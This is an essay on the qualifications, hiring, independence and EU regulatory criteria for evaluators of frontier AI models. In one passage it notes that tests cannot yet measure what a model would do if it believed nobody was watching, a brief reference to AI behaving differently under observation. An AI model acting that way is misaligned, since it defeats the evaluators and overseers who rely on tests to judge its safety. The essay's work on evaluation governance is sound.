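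British nuclear site licences apply a similar idea to staff, allowing only a "suitably qualified and experienced person" to perform duties that could affect safety. The licence conditions also require suitable training for everyone responsible for operations that could affect safety, according to *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence*, from the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR defines competence as the ability to put skills and knowledge into practice and do a job effectively and efficiently "to an established standard". By this definition, a certificate is evidence of competence rather than competence itself. ONR can also have a person removed from certain controlling roles if it considers them unfit.

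The last phrase of this definition is the hardest to apply to AI evaluators. A nuclear site can write down what a control-room operator must do and watch a trainee do it on a simulator. Nobody has written an equivalent standard for reviewing an argument that a model can be trusted. Until somebody does, "suitably qualified and experienced" will mean whatever the employer decides, and accreditation bodies will have little to check against.

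### Does that experience transfer to AI?

Feakins and colleagues make the strongest case that safety engineering expertise transfers to AI. Much of what safety engineers know is not specific to reactors or aircraft. They list hazards, record who accepted which remaining risk and why, and keep the safety case up to date until the system retires. They can also recognise ideas that their field has already rejected. AI researchers had recommended that developers write "risk cases" alongside safety cases, apparently unaware that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected the idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that people in safety-critical industries know how to judge whether an organisation looks for its own weaknesses and learns from near misses.

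The objection is that these skills developed around systems whose failures engineers could count and whose designs stayed fixed. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. A new AI model may also appear before reviewers have finished assessing the last one, and its abilities emerge from training without anyone designing them. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for AI. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites an estimate that AI companies had less than a 20 per cent chance of producing safety cases that deserve high confidence, and notes that none had yet published a comprehensive one.

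Safety engineers have estimated the risk of rare disasters by splitting them into smaller failures they can study, as the American Reactor Safety Study did for catastrophic reactor accidents in 1975. AI analysts can do something similar, because they can test individual steps even when they can't test the whole disaster. For example, a risk model that used the virologists' forecast of how many beginners would succeed without AI would have put the probability of that step far too high, and Active Site's trial would have corrected it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking risk models against uplift trials in this way. They also want developers to update the risk models when something important changes, such as the release of a much stronger model, rather than on fixed dates.

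That reply works for some of the job. Evaluators can measure steps that involve people working at a bench or attacking a test network, but they can't yet measure steps that depend on what a model would do if it believed nobody was watching. Tests of a valve don't have this problem, because a valve can't detect that it is being tested. Experienced safety assessors who learn how AI systems work can probably contribute a lot to inability arguments and much of control. Their experience is a weaker qualification for trustworthiness arguments, though they could still ask whether the evidence supports the claim.

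Assessors' intuitions are less likely to transfer than their methods. Someone who has assessed reactors for 20 years has learned which oddities in a reactor's safety case signal trouble, but those cues may not apply to a safety case for a language model. A regulator could use the planted-error test to measure how much does carry over, by giving the same AI safety case, with known flaws hidden in it, to nuclear or aviation assessors and to AI researchers, and counting the flaws each group finds. The assessors would probably catch more of the missing arguments and unrecorded assumptions, and the AI researchers more of the badly designed tests, in which case a review team would need both.

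## How employers choose evaluators

Most evaluation work has no written standard, so each employer decides for itself who can do it. Specialist evaluation organizations mostly prefer to watch a candidate do part of the job rather than read a list of qualifications. Research on hiring supports that preference, though less strongly than it once seemed to.

### What the adverts ask for

In job adverts from March, METR (2026) required no degree or minimum years of experience for its main research post. It wanted people who had seen frontier machine-learning research go well and badly, and who could take a large software project from idea to delivery. The salary range was $285,548 to $503,116, with more for exceptional people. METR did require at least eight years' professional experience for an engineer to run its cloud computing, along with knowledge of specific Amazon services.

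The difference makes sense. Hardly anyone has spent eight years evaluating AI agents, but cloud engineering is old enough for people to have eight years of experience in it. That experience probably taught them something, because engineers usually find out within hours when a system is broken.

METR's criteria also change with the work. In an earlier advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR looked for scientists who write great papers and "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations". By March it was hiring mainly for a team that runs existing evaluations on each new model, which requires engineering more than research science. Someone very good at one of these jobs might be mediocre at the other.

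Other employers' job adverts from 2024 and 2025 resembled METR's, but governments add formal rules. The table includes the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission. It also includes the US federal standard for computer scientists, which matters for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation because the center is part of a federal agency.

| Employer and post | Degree | Years | Nationality or clearance |
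|---|---|---|---|
| METR, researcher | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| METR, cloud engineer | None stated | Eight | None stated |
| Apollo Research, evaluations researcher | None; self-taught applicants welcome | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, technical posts | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | Varies | None for most posts |
| AI Security Institute, technical posts | Varies | Varies | Criminal record check and basic clearance; some posts need more |
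| European AI Office, technology specialist | Three years of university study | One | EU citizenship |
| US federal computer scientist | Bachelor's, with set hours in computing, mathematics or statistics | Depends on grade | Usually US citizenship, with a background check |

None of these posts strictly requires a doctorate. Google DeepMind has commonly asked its research scientists for one, but accepted equivalent experience. Doctorates still seem to help when they aren't required. METR wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that its recent hires included excellent researchers "out of top PhD programs".

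Requiring a degree would exclude some of the people who do best in red-teaming contests. But without that requirement, employers may default to people they know, and Kalkar and colleagues have warned that evaluators and developers already share too many social networks.

METR's research adverts don't list knowledge of biology or network security as a requirement, which is consistent with its admission that it lacked the expertise to examine some of Anthropic's claims. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for a much wider team, including experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety. They also recommend that audits examine the incentives inside the company. No single advert could list all that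 expertise, so an employer has to decide what its team lacks before deciding whom to hire.

### How candidates prove themselves

METR's *Careers* page lists a screening test in coding, one or more take-home work tests, technical interviews, behavioural interviews and an in-office trial of about two days. Most candidates go through some of these steps, and METR pays for the tests and the trial. In its earlier research advert, METR said it judged candidates "primarily through work tests".

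Apollo Research's job adverts described a screening interview, a take-home test of a couple of hours, three technical interviews on tasks similar to the work, and a final interview with the chief executive. The British institute has also used a take-home test, which candidates then discuss in an interview.

Take-home tests have become harder to trust. METR's standing notice for general applicants, first posted in 2023, mentions tests of up to three hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an Anthropic model could complete software tasks of about that length four times out of five. A good answer may therefore show little about the candidate. Discussing the answer afterwards helps, and so does the trial in the office, where the employer can see how a candidate directs a model and whether they notice its mistakes. A test that banned AI would measure a way of working that evaluators have largely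 given up.

The same notice describes an ideal trial of one to four weeks. A two-day trial is easier for a candidate who already has a job, but it is too short to show whether they would stay careful in the third week of reading transcripts.

### What each method predicts

Psychologists measure a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance, which most studies measure by supervisors' ratings. Validity ranges from 0 for a useless method to 1 for a perfect one. For many years employers relied on a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which ranked work samples (tests that copy part of the job) highest. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and lowered most of the estimates.

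| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Chance that the higher scorer of two candidates performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | Under 0.10 | Under 54% |

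The last column is calculated from the 2022 figures. If scores and performance follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the chance that the higher-scoring of two candidates is the better performer is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Even the best single method picks the wrong candidate more than a third of the time.

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a written scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewers ask what they like and form an impression. Structuring an interview takes an afternoon of preparation and roughly doubles its validity as a predictor of job performance.

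The figures fell because of a dispute about a statistical correction. Researchers can observe the performance only of people whom an employer hired. If the employer hired on the test, nearly everyone in the study scored well, and the narrow spread of scores hides part of what the test can predict. Statisticians correct for this with

corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

where U is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.43 if U is 1.5, but only 0.33 if U is 1.1. Earlier reviews had applied large corrections across the board. Sackett and colleagues objected that most studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer had not chosen by that test, so U should have been close to 1. Work samples fell mainly for a different reason, which is that a later review had found lower correlations than the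 one Schmidt and Hunter used.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that dropping the correction makes selection methods look weaker than they are. Sackett's group answered that nobody should apply it without sound data on how much the range of scores had narrowed. In 2024, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues looked only at studies from this century and got a still lower estimate for cognitive tests, 0.22. This dispute is mostly about cognitive tests, so its outcome would matter little to an employer choosing between experience and a structured interview. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) pooled 81 studies and found a correlation of just 0.06 between experience gained before hiring and later performance. Requiring a minimum number of years can still screen out people who have never done the work, but ranking the remaining candidates by years of experience is little better than choosing at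 random.

Methods also work better together. If we assume, for example, that a structured interview and a work sample correlate at 0.3, their best combination has a validity of about 0.47 and picks the better of two candidates about 66 per cent of the time.

The 1998 review gave 0.26 for reference checks and 0.44 for job tryouts, in which an employer hires people with little screening and watches how they do for some months. METR's two days cover much less work. References are probably more useful for evaluators than the 0.26 suggests, since a former colleague may know whether the candidate kept secrets and reported results that the boss didn't want.

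All of this evidence comes from other jobs and uses supervisors' ratings. A supervisor can see whether an evaluator's code runs and a report arrives on time, but may never learn that the evaluator missed a dangerous ability. The ratings may therefore reflect speed and pleasantness more than the most important skill, finding dangerous abilities.

No single employer could easily check whether its own tests predict job performance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a validity of 0.33, it would need test scores and performance records for about 70 people, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Several employers would have to give the same test and pool the results. The planted-error test would be a natural choice, with the errors hidden in transcripts and logs. A few years later, the employers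 could compare the scores with performance records.

### Where evaluators learn the work

In an older post, *METR is hiring ML research engineers and scientists*, METR wrote that the main bottleneck on its tests of whether AI can do machine-learning research was finding people with substantial experience of such research. Universities teach parts of the job, but few courses cover elicitation or reading agents' transcripts, and short programmes have filled some of the gap. ARENA, a boot camp in London, teaches machine-learning engineering over several weeks and includes a part on evaluating language models. MATS, through which Active Site recruits fellows, places people with a research mentor for some months.

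These programmes give a newcomer something to show an employer, such as a working evaluation or a paper. It is less clear how much they teach, because they choose among many applicants and their graduates might have done well anyway. Comparing applicants they narrowly admitted with those they narrowly rejected would help to answer this.

Contract work can also lead to a permanent job. In 2026, METR hired some of its strongest infrastructure contractors permanently after seeing months of their work, which is better evidence of ability than an interview.

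### What developers require of outside assessors

A developer choosing an outside evaluator has a similar problem, except that it will bear the consequences of the findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the expertise the Forum's member companies want for each kind of assessment.

| Assessment | What the assessor does | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests | AI architectures, statistics, the field of the risk |
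| Methodology review | Checks whether the tests measure the danger | Evaluation science, the field of the risk |
| Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from results to a safety claim | Structured safety arguments, systems thinking, the field of the risk |
| Open-ended assessment | Applies its own methods | Elicitation, threat modelling, evaluation methods, the field of the risk |
| Adversarial testing | Attacks the safeguards | Red-teaming, plus specialist knowledge such as alternative notations for chemicals |

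This list is more useful than a general demand for "qualified" assessors because it ties each skill to a task. A reviewer of methods might notice that a biology exam tests textbook knowledge and not weapon-making, yet miss a bug that appears only when somebody reruns the test. But the Forum doesn't say how an assessor would prove they have any of these skills. For experts who supplement a company's own team, it mentions "significant credibility in the specialized field", which is peer reputation. It also reports that few people combine elicitation skill with deep domain knowledge, and that standards for qualifying assessors are at an early stage.

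The developers' own safety policies are no more specific. SaferAI's December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve policies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. One policy lost marks partly because it had no criteria for reviewers' expertise. Much of the policies' wording was like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which lets a company choose any assessor and still comply. The researchers graded only the written policies and warn that practice may differ, so a developer without published criteria may still choose its assessors well, though outsiders have no way to tell.

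### Vetting people for access

Developers also want to know that an assessor can protect confidential information. The Forum wants assessors to demonstrate this "security readiness" before they get privileged access. A leak could be serious because OpenAI has given some testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and direct access to the models' written reasoning.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to sort the risks of such access into seven kinds, including theft of the model, theft of an evaluator's login, and access that stays open after the work has ended. The paper recommends familiar security practices, such as giving people only the access their task requires and setting an end date. Google supported the project, but the list is sound, and it assigns some duties to the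 developer and others to the evaluator.

Evaluators have set confidentiality rules for their own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, from public to information restricted to a few people. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), each new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower it must make the case. In late 2025 Apollo was also working towards formal certification of its information security.

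When these rules let only three people see the evidence, only those three can catch a mistake in it, so an evaluator that silos its most sensitive work needs unusually good people on that work. A team also can't quickly add a virologist halfway through an assessment if the virologist must be vetted first.

### A small field with sudden money

Few people evaluate frontier models, even at the companies that develop them. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent, worked full-time on safety. Glass.ai used public sources such as LinkedIn profiles, and three of the companies said its numbers were too low but did not provide their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work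 of all its key teams. Even if the true number were three times as high, only some of those people would be evaluators.

Funding for evaluators has grown quickly. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and in August 2026 announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Paying 50 researchers at the midpoint of METR's salary range would cost about $20 million a year, so the new commitments could cover more than three years of those salaries, not counting computing and other costs. METR, at least, probably now has more trouble finding people than paying them.

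Smaller evaluators with the right skills may still turn in easy tests because they can't afford hard ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a client wanted a harder version of a hacking benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he says the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or about a tenth of METR's 2024 income.

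### Why the best-qualified people have the closest ties

The people who know most about how AI developers train and monitor their models have usually worked for one. They may still own shares in the company, have friends there, or hope to go back. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million of a company's shares and a damaging report would cut the share price by 5 per cent. They would lose $100,000 by signing that report, about a third of the lowest salary in METR's range for research roles.

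Barring former employees who hold a stake in an AI company from all evaluation work would mean losing knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Apollo Research takes a middle course and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of the evaluation of that company. This rule is clear, but a small team may lose the one person who knows where to look for problems. That person could instead brief the team on where to look, and leave the testing, grading and sign-off to others. The report should then say who gave the briefing and what stake they hold in the company.

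Evaluation organisations can also have financial ties to AI companies, and they handle them differently. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It is funded by donations and a small contract from the European AI Office. Apollo Research asks clients to pay a fair market price, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluators, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a pool or from governments.

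METR's approach looks the most independent, but METR still needs the companies' permission and uses large amounts of free model time from them. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, so a thousand runs at that price would cost $168,000. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have told her the same thing. She asked what they were leaving out of their reports so that companies would let them back in.

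This dependence grows as evaluators gain skill. They learn a developer's systems by working inside them, so those whom companies invite back become the most capable and also have the most to lose from a harsh report. Evaluators do seem able to bargain, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* credits Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with allowing more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations.

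More than 200 researchers and evaluators called for common standards in independent evaluation in a September 2026 letter, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The signers included the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and an OpenAI whistleblower. They urged companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees.

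Giving several groups access may be the most useful of these ideas. It makes a lenient evaluator easier to spot, because another team has seen the same evidence, and it lets outsiders compare the groups' competence. It would work poorly if the company picked all the groups. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the danger to bond ratings before the 2008 crash, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She and Anthropic both favour pooled funding, which would remove evaluators' fear of losing a client but not their fear of losing access. Removing the second fear takes either a legal right of entry or a contract that the company can't quietly let lapse.

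### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on company staff, who know which records exist and what they mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

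KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three gave their account on social media and in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said he was told, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for work and had failed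 to get the IT department to remove her access. She thought that the reasons the three had received didn't make sense, and that the dismissals served as a warning to other staff not to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI rejects all of this. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, agreed with the letter's recommendations, and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

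The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't described a specific violation, so outsiders can't check its reasons, and the former employees have an interest in defending their own account. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to share sensitive information can still break a rule about handling it.

Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even an evaluator with excellent staff will learn much less from employees who think answering a question could get them fired. Before an assessment starts, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing who may talk to whom, which records each contact may share, and who decides on requests the agreement doesn't cover. If the company later dismissed an employee over what they told the evaluator, either side could use the agreement to show whether the employee had broken its terms.

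## European Union criteria for qualified evaluators

The European Union has set out what evaluators of the most advanced AI models should be able to show, which few employers have done in any detail. But the code is voluntary, and developers apply its criteria to evaluators they choose.

### How the AI Act and the Code fit together

The 2024 AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the European Union to document their models and publish a summary of the content used to train them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models, must also evaluate them and address risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that between 5 and 15 companies have such models.

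The Act doesn't define a qualified evaluator for this work, but its Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, partly does. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the official copy, dated 10 July 2025, and lists the signatories. The Code's criteria for evaluators are in the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), which applies only to models with systemic risk.

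Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have to obey the Act either way. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Other providers have to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A signatory that ignored the criteria for evaluators would therefore lose its easiest way of showing that it had obeyed the Act, but following them isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

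The list has 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta hasn't signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list either.

Even signatories don't have to apply the criteria to every test. The criteria apply to evaluations in the full risk assessment that the Code requires before a model goes on the market. They don't apply to the "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, that signatories can run during development. This exemption is reasonable because a company may run thousands of quick checks while training a model, but a weak team could misread one and miss a reason to start the full assessment sooner.

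### What a developer's evaluation team should have

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, the teams that run evaluations should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Three "indicative" qualifications follow:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or comparable experience in research or engineering, if it is relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed a published method for evaluating that risk, if the method is peer-reviewed or widely used
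- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, comparable experience from studying it or from a field whose knowledge transfers directly.

These are only indications, so someone with none of them could still be qualified, and a team whose members each have one could still be unqualified. For example, five virologists with doctorates would lack the technical half of the expertise set out in the Code if none of them could do elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability).

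Of the Code's three indicators, having built an evaluation method is the best because outsiders can examine the work. Even so, a test may become widely used because it is cheap to run, and a name on a paper doesn't show what that person did. Years of experience are a weak guide to performance. A doctorate would be a poor requirement on its own, but the Code accepts comparable experience instead.

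None of the indicators measures how well someone evaluates models today, but other parts of the Code come closer. Evaluations must use state-of-the-art elicitation, and the evaluators must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. The glossary's examples of sound practice include adequate sample sizes, measuring statistical power, repeating tests under different conditions, and inspecting transcripts in detail. An employer could more easily turn that list into a work test than interpret "widely used".

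Good evaluators also need time, computing power, engineers and access to the model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. OpenAI, which signed the Code, gave SecureBio four days to test Astra. If OpenAI relied on that test to comply with the Code, the Commission's AI Office would have reason to ask why four days were enough.

### What an outside evaluator must have

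Appendix 3.5 adds evaluations by independent outsiders and sets stricter requirements for their skills. To be adequately qualified, an outside evaluator must have "significant domain expertise" in the risk and be technically skilled and experienced in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. The appendix doesn't mention a degree, a number of years of experience or any accreditation.

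Requiring experience evaluating models keeps out beginners, but it could also protect established evaluators from competition, since developers decide who gets access to unreleased models. A newcomer can still build a track record by evaluating models whose weights anyone can download. Developers that want more evaluators to choose from could say in advance that they would accept such a record.

The Code also defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must otherwise be free from the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions. Contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies can help secure that freedom.

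How strict this is depends on what "dependence" means. Suppose two evaluators each earn €4 million a year, of which a developer pays one €200,000 and the other €2.4 million. If they lost that client, the first would lose 5 per cent of its income and could carry on, while the second would lose 60 per cent and probably have to dismiss staff. The Code doesn't set a percentage, so a developer could argue that both are independent because both charge a normal market fee.

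Operational dependence is harder to define. A sensible test is whether the developer can influence the conclusions, for example by vetoing publication, as Anthropic could have done with METR's reviews. The drafters can't have meant the term literally, because nobody can test a closed model without the developer's permission. A literal reading would disqualify every outside evaluator, including METR, which takes no money from AI companies. For evaluators who test a model after its release, the Code already limits the developer's influence. A developer normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, and it mustn't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

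### When nobody qualified is available

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. To use the second exception, it must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office.

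The exception is justified because few organisations know both how to test models and how, say, a nerve agent is made. Without it, a shortage of specialists could block a release, or a developer might hire an unqualified evaluator to meet the requirement. An unqualified evaluator may be worse than none if its report makes the results of a weak test look confirmed.

A developer using the exception honestly would have to open its call about 11 weeks before the release, probably before the model had finished training. The call and the testing would take 20 business days each, or eight weeks in total, and contracts and security checks might add three more. In the call, the developer would name the risk, offer reasonable pay and the access the work needs, and say what evidence of skill it would accept.

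A developer that wanted the exception could open a 20-business-day call for evaluators on terms chosen to deter suitable applicants, such as four days of testing, pay below the cost of the work, or a developer veto over publication. It could then report that it had searched and found nobody. The AI Office could catch this by asking for the text of the call, the list of applicants and the reasons for rejecting each one. If several good evaluators declined for the same reason, the terms were probably the problem.

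Extra uncertainty should also affect the terms on which a developer releases a model, and adding a sentence about it to the report is not enough. In the earlier invented test of office networks, the first measurement was only about half the real success rate, so a developer whose score falls below a threshold for extra safeguards should consider applying them anyway if nobody outside has checked its work.

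### Four candidates

Suppose a developer needs to test whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and four people apply.

| Candidate | Indicative qualification for the developer's own team | Qualified to act alone as an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist with ten years in laboratories and no AI experience | Doctorate and relevant work | No, has never evaluated a model |
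| Self-taught engineer who built a widely used test of models' biology skills | Evaluation method | Doubtful, may not know enough biology |
| New machine-learning doctor whose thesis was on faster image generators | Doctorate, if it counts as relevant | No, lacks both biology and evaluation experience |
| Former employee who built such tests at this developer for five years and holds €400,000 of its shares | Relevant work | Skilled enough, but probably not independent |

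The virologist can decide which laboratory steps are dangerous and tell a working protocol from one that only looks plausible. But even experts often get practical questions in their own field wrong, so the developer could test this one by hiding mistakes in a set of model answers and seeing whether the virologist finds them.

How far the engineer qualifies depends on who wrote the test's questions. If biologists wrote them and the engineer built the software that runs and scores them, the test's popularity shows engineering skill but is little evidence of biological knowledge. The engineer would then be a strong member of a team but a poor choice to judge alone whether the model's advice would work. Unlike an employer that requires degrees, the Code does not exclude this person.

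Whether a doctorate in machine learning qualifies someone depends on how the developer reads the phrase "relevant to the systemic risk". On a narrow reading, a thesis about image generators doesn't count if the risk involves pathogens. On a broad reading, any machine-learning doctorate counts, because the risk comes from an AI model. The broad reading makes sense for the technical half of a team, but the doctorate isn't evidence of domain knowledge. In practice, the developer should ignore the degree and test how well the candidate can elicit a model's capabilities with a limited budget and a few days.

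The former employee is the most capable of the four and could join the developer's own team immediately, because Appendix 3.4 does not require independence. As an outside evaluator of the same company, the former employee would have a clear financial interest in a good result because of their shares. The shares might count as "dependence" if they make up nearly all of the person's savings but not if they make up a tenth, and a developer is unlikely to ask. The safer course is to treat the person as not independent until they have sold the shares. The definition covers only ties to the developer under evaluation, so the former employee could legally test a rival's model. They could then have an interest in a bad result, since a damaging report on a rival might raise the value of their shares.

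### What a team needs and what each person needs

The four could make a good team for the developer. The virologist would choose the dangerous steps and grade the answers, the engineer would build the test, the machine-learning PhD would work on elicitation, and the former employee would know where such tests usually go wrong. If none of them had statistical training, they would need to add someone who did. At least two people should understand each important step so they can check each other's work.

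Under the Code, a team can combine its members' skills, since Appendix 3.4 applies to teams and an outside evaluator can be an organisation, so no individual has to be both a virologist and an engineer. But a former employee's shares are still a conflict of interest even if their colleagues are independent, and one person can leak a confidential file. Each member therefore needs to be discreet, declare their own interests, and say when a question is outside their knowledge. An organisation can keep someone with a conflict off the evaluation, as Apollo Research does, but a freelancer with shares has no colleague to take over the work.

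Security is mostly the organisation's responsibility. Even if the virologist is trustworthy, they might fail the Code's requirement by working from a home laptop.

The AI Office is still working out how to apply these criteria. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. It chose participants for their experience with high-quality evaluations, their published work on AI governance, or both. Evaluators know the job best, but they also benefit if the criteria describe people like them. The AI Office has since published a report on the workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

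### The scientific panel

The Commission uses different criteria for its own advisers on the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advises it on how to evaluate models. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission asked candidates for a doctorate or equivalent experience, professional experience, and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. Candidates also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. One area covers benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies, deployment evaluations and forecasting, so a good forecaster and a good trial statistician would qualify under the same heading. The others include risk assessment, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power.

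Candidates couldn't work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They had to declare relevant jobs, consultancy and research funding from the previous five years, the interests of close relatives, and shares worth more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field. The threshold applies to each company separately, so somebody with €9,000 in each of three AI companies could answer "no" to the question about shares. A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, but the Commission can reject a candidate or keep a member out of particular discussions. A former employee with €400,000 of shares could therefore apply after leaving the developer.

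In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 people for renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Most members work in universities. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung had led or helped lead the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which charges clients for its evaluations. The call doesn't specify what happens when a candidate's organisation, rather than the candidate, has a contract with a developer, but the Commission publishes the members' declarations, so outsiders can inspect them.

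Nationality also mattered in choosing the panel. At least four-fifths of the members had to be citizens of the European Union or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country in that group could have more than three. Going by the nationalities on the European Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members meet the first condition, one more than the minimum. These rules give the panel broad political legitimacy, but they could exclude a fourth candidate from one country in favor of a less qualified candidate from another.

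The selection criteria suit an advisory body, where a research record is good evidence of expertise. Such a record is weaker evidence that someone can run an evaluation, yet the Commission may appoint panel members directly to do that. Before the Commission appoints any expert to evaluate a model on its behalf, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Few experienced evaluators could have avoided a contract of some kind, but the Commission only has to take contracts into account, so it can treat a confidentiality agreement differently from a large fee.

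### What signatories report, and enforcement so far

Each signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time its model goes on the market, or shortly afterwards in some cases. In the report, the company must explain why it chose its outside evaluators, with reference to the qualification criteria, and describe the access and resources they had. The public summary needn't include any of this. No signatory appears to have published its explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether companies apply the criteria seriously or only attach CVs. Companies could use as a template the safety framework that METR (2025) released into the public domain, which has separate sections on qualified evaluation teams and independent external evaluators.

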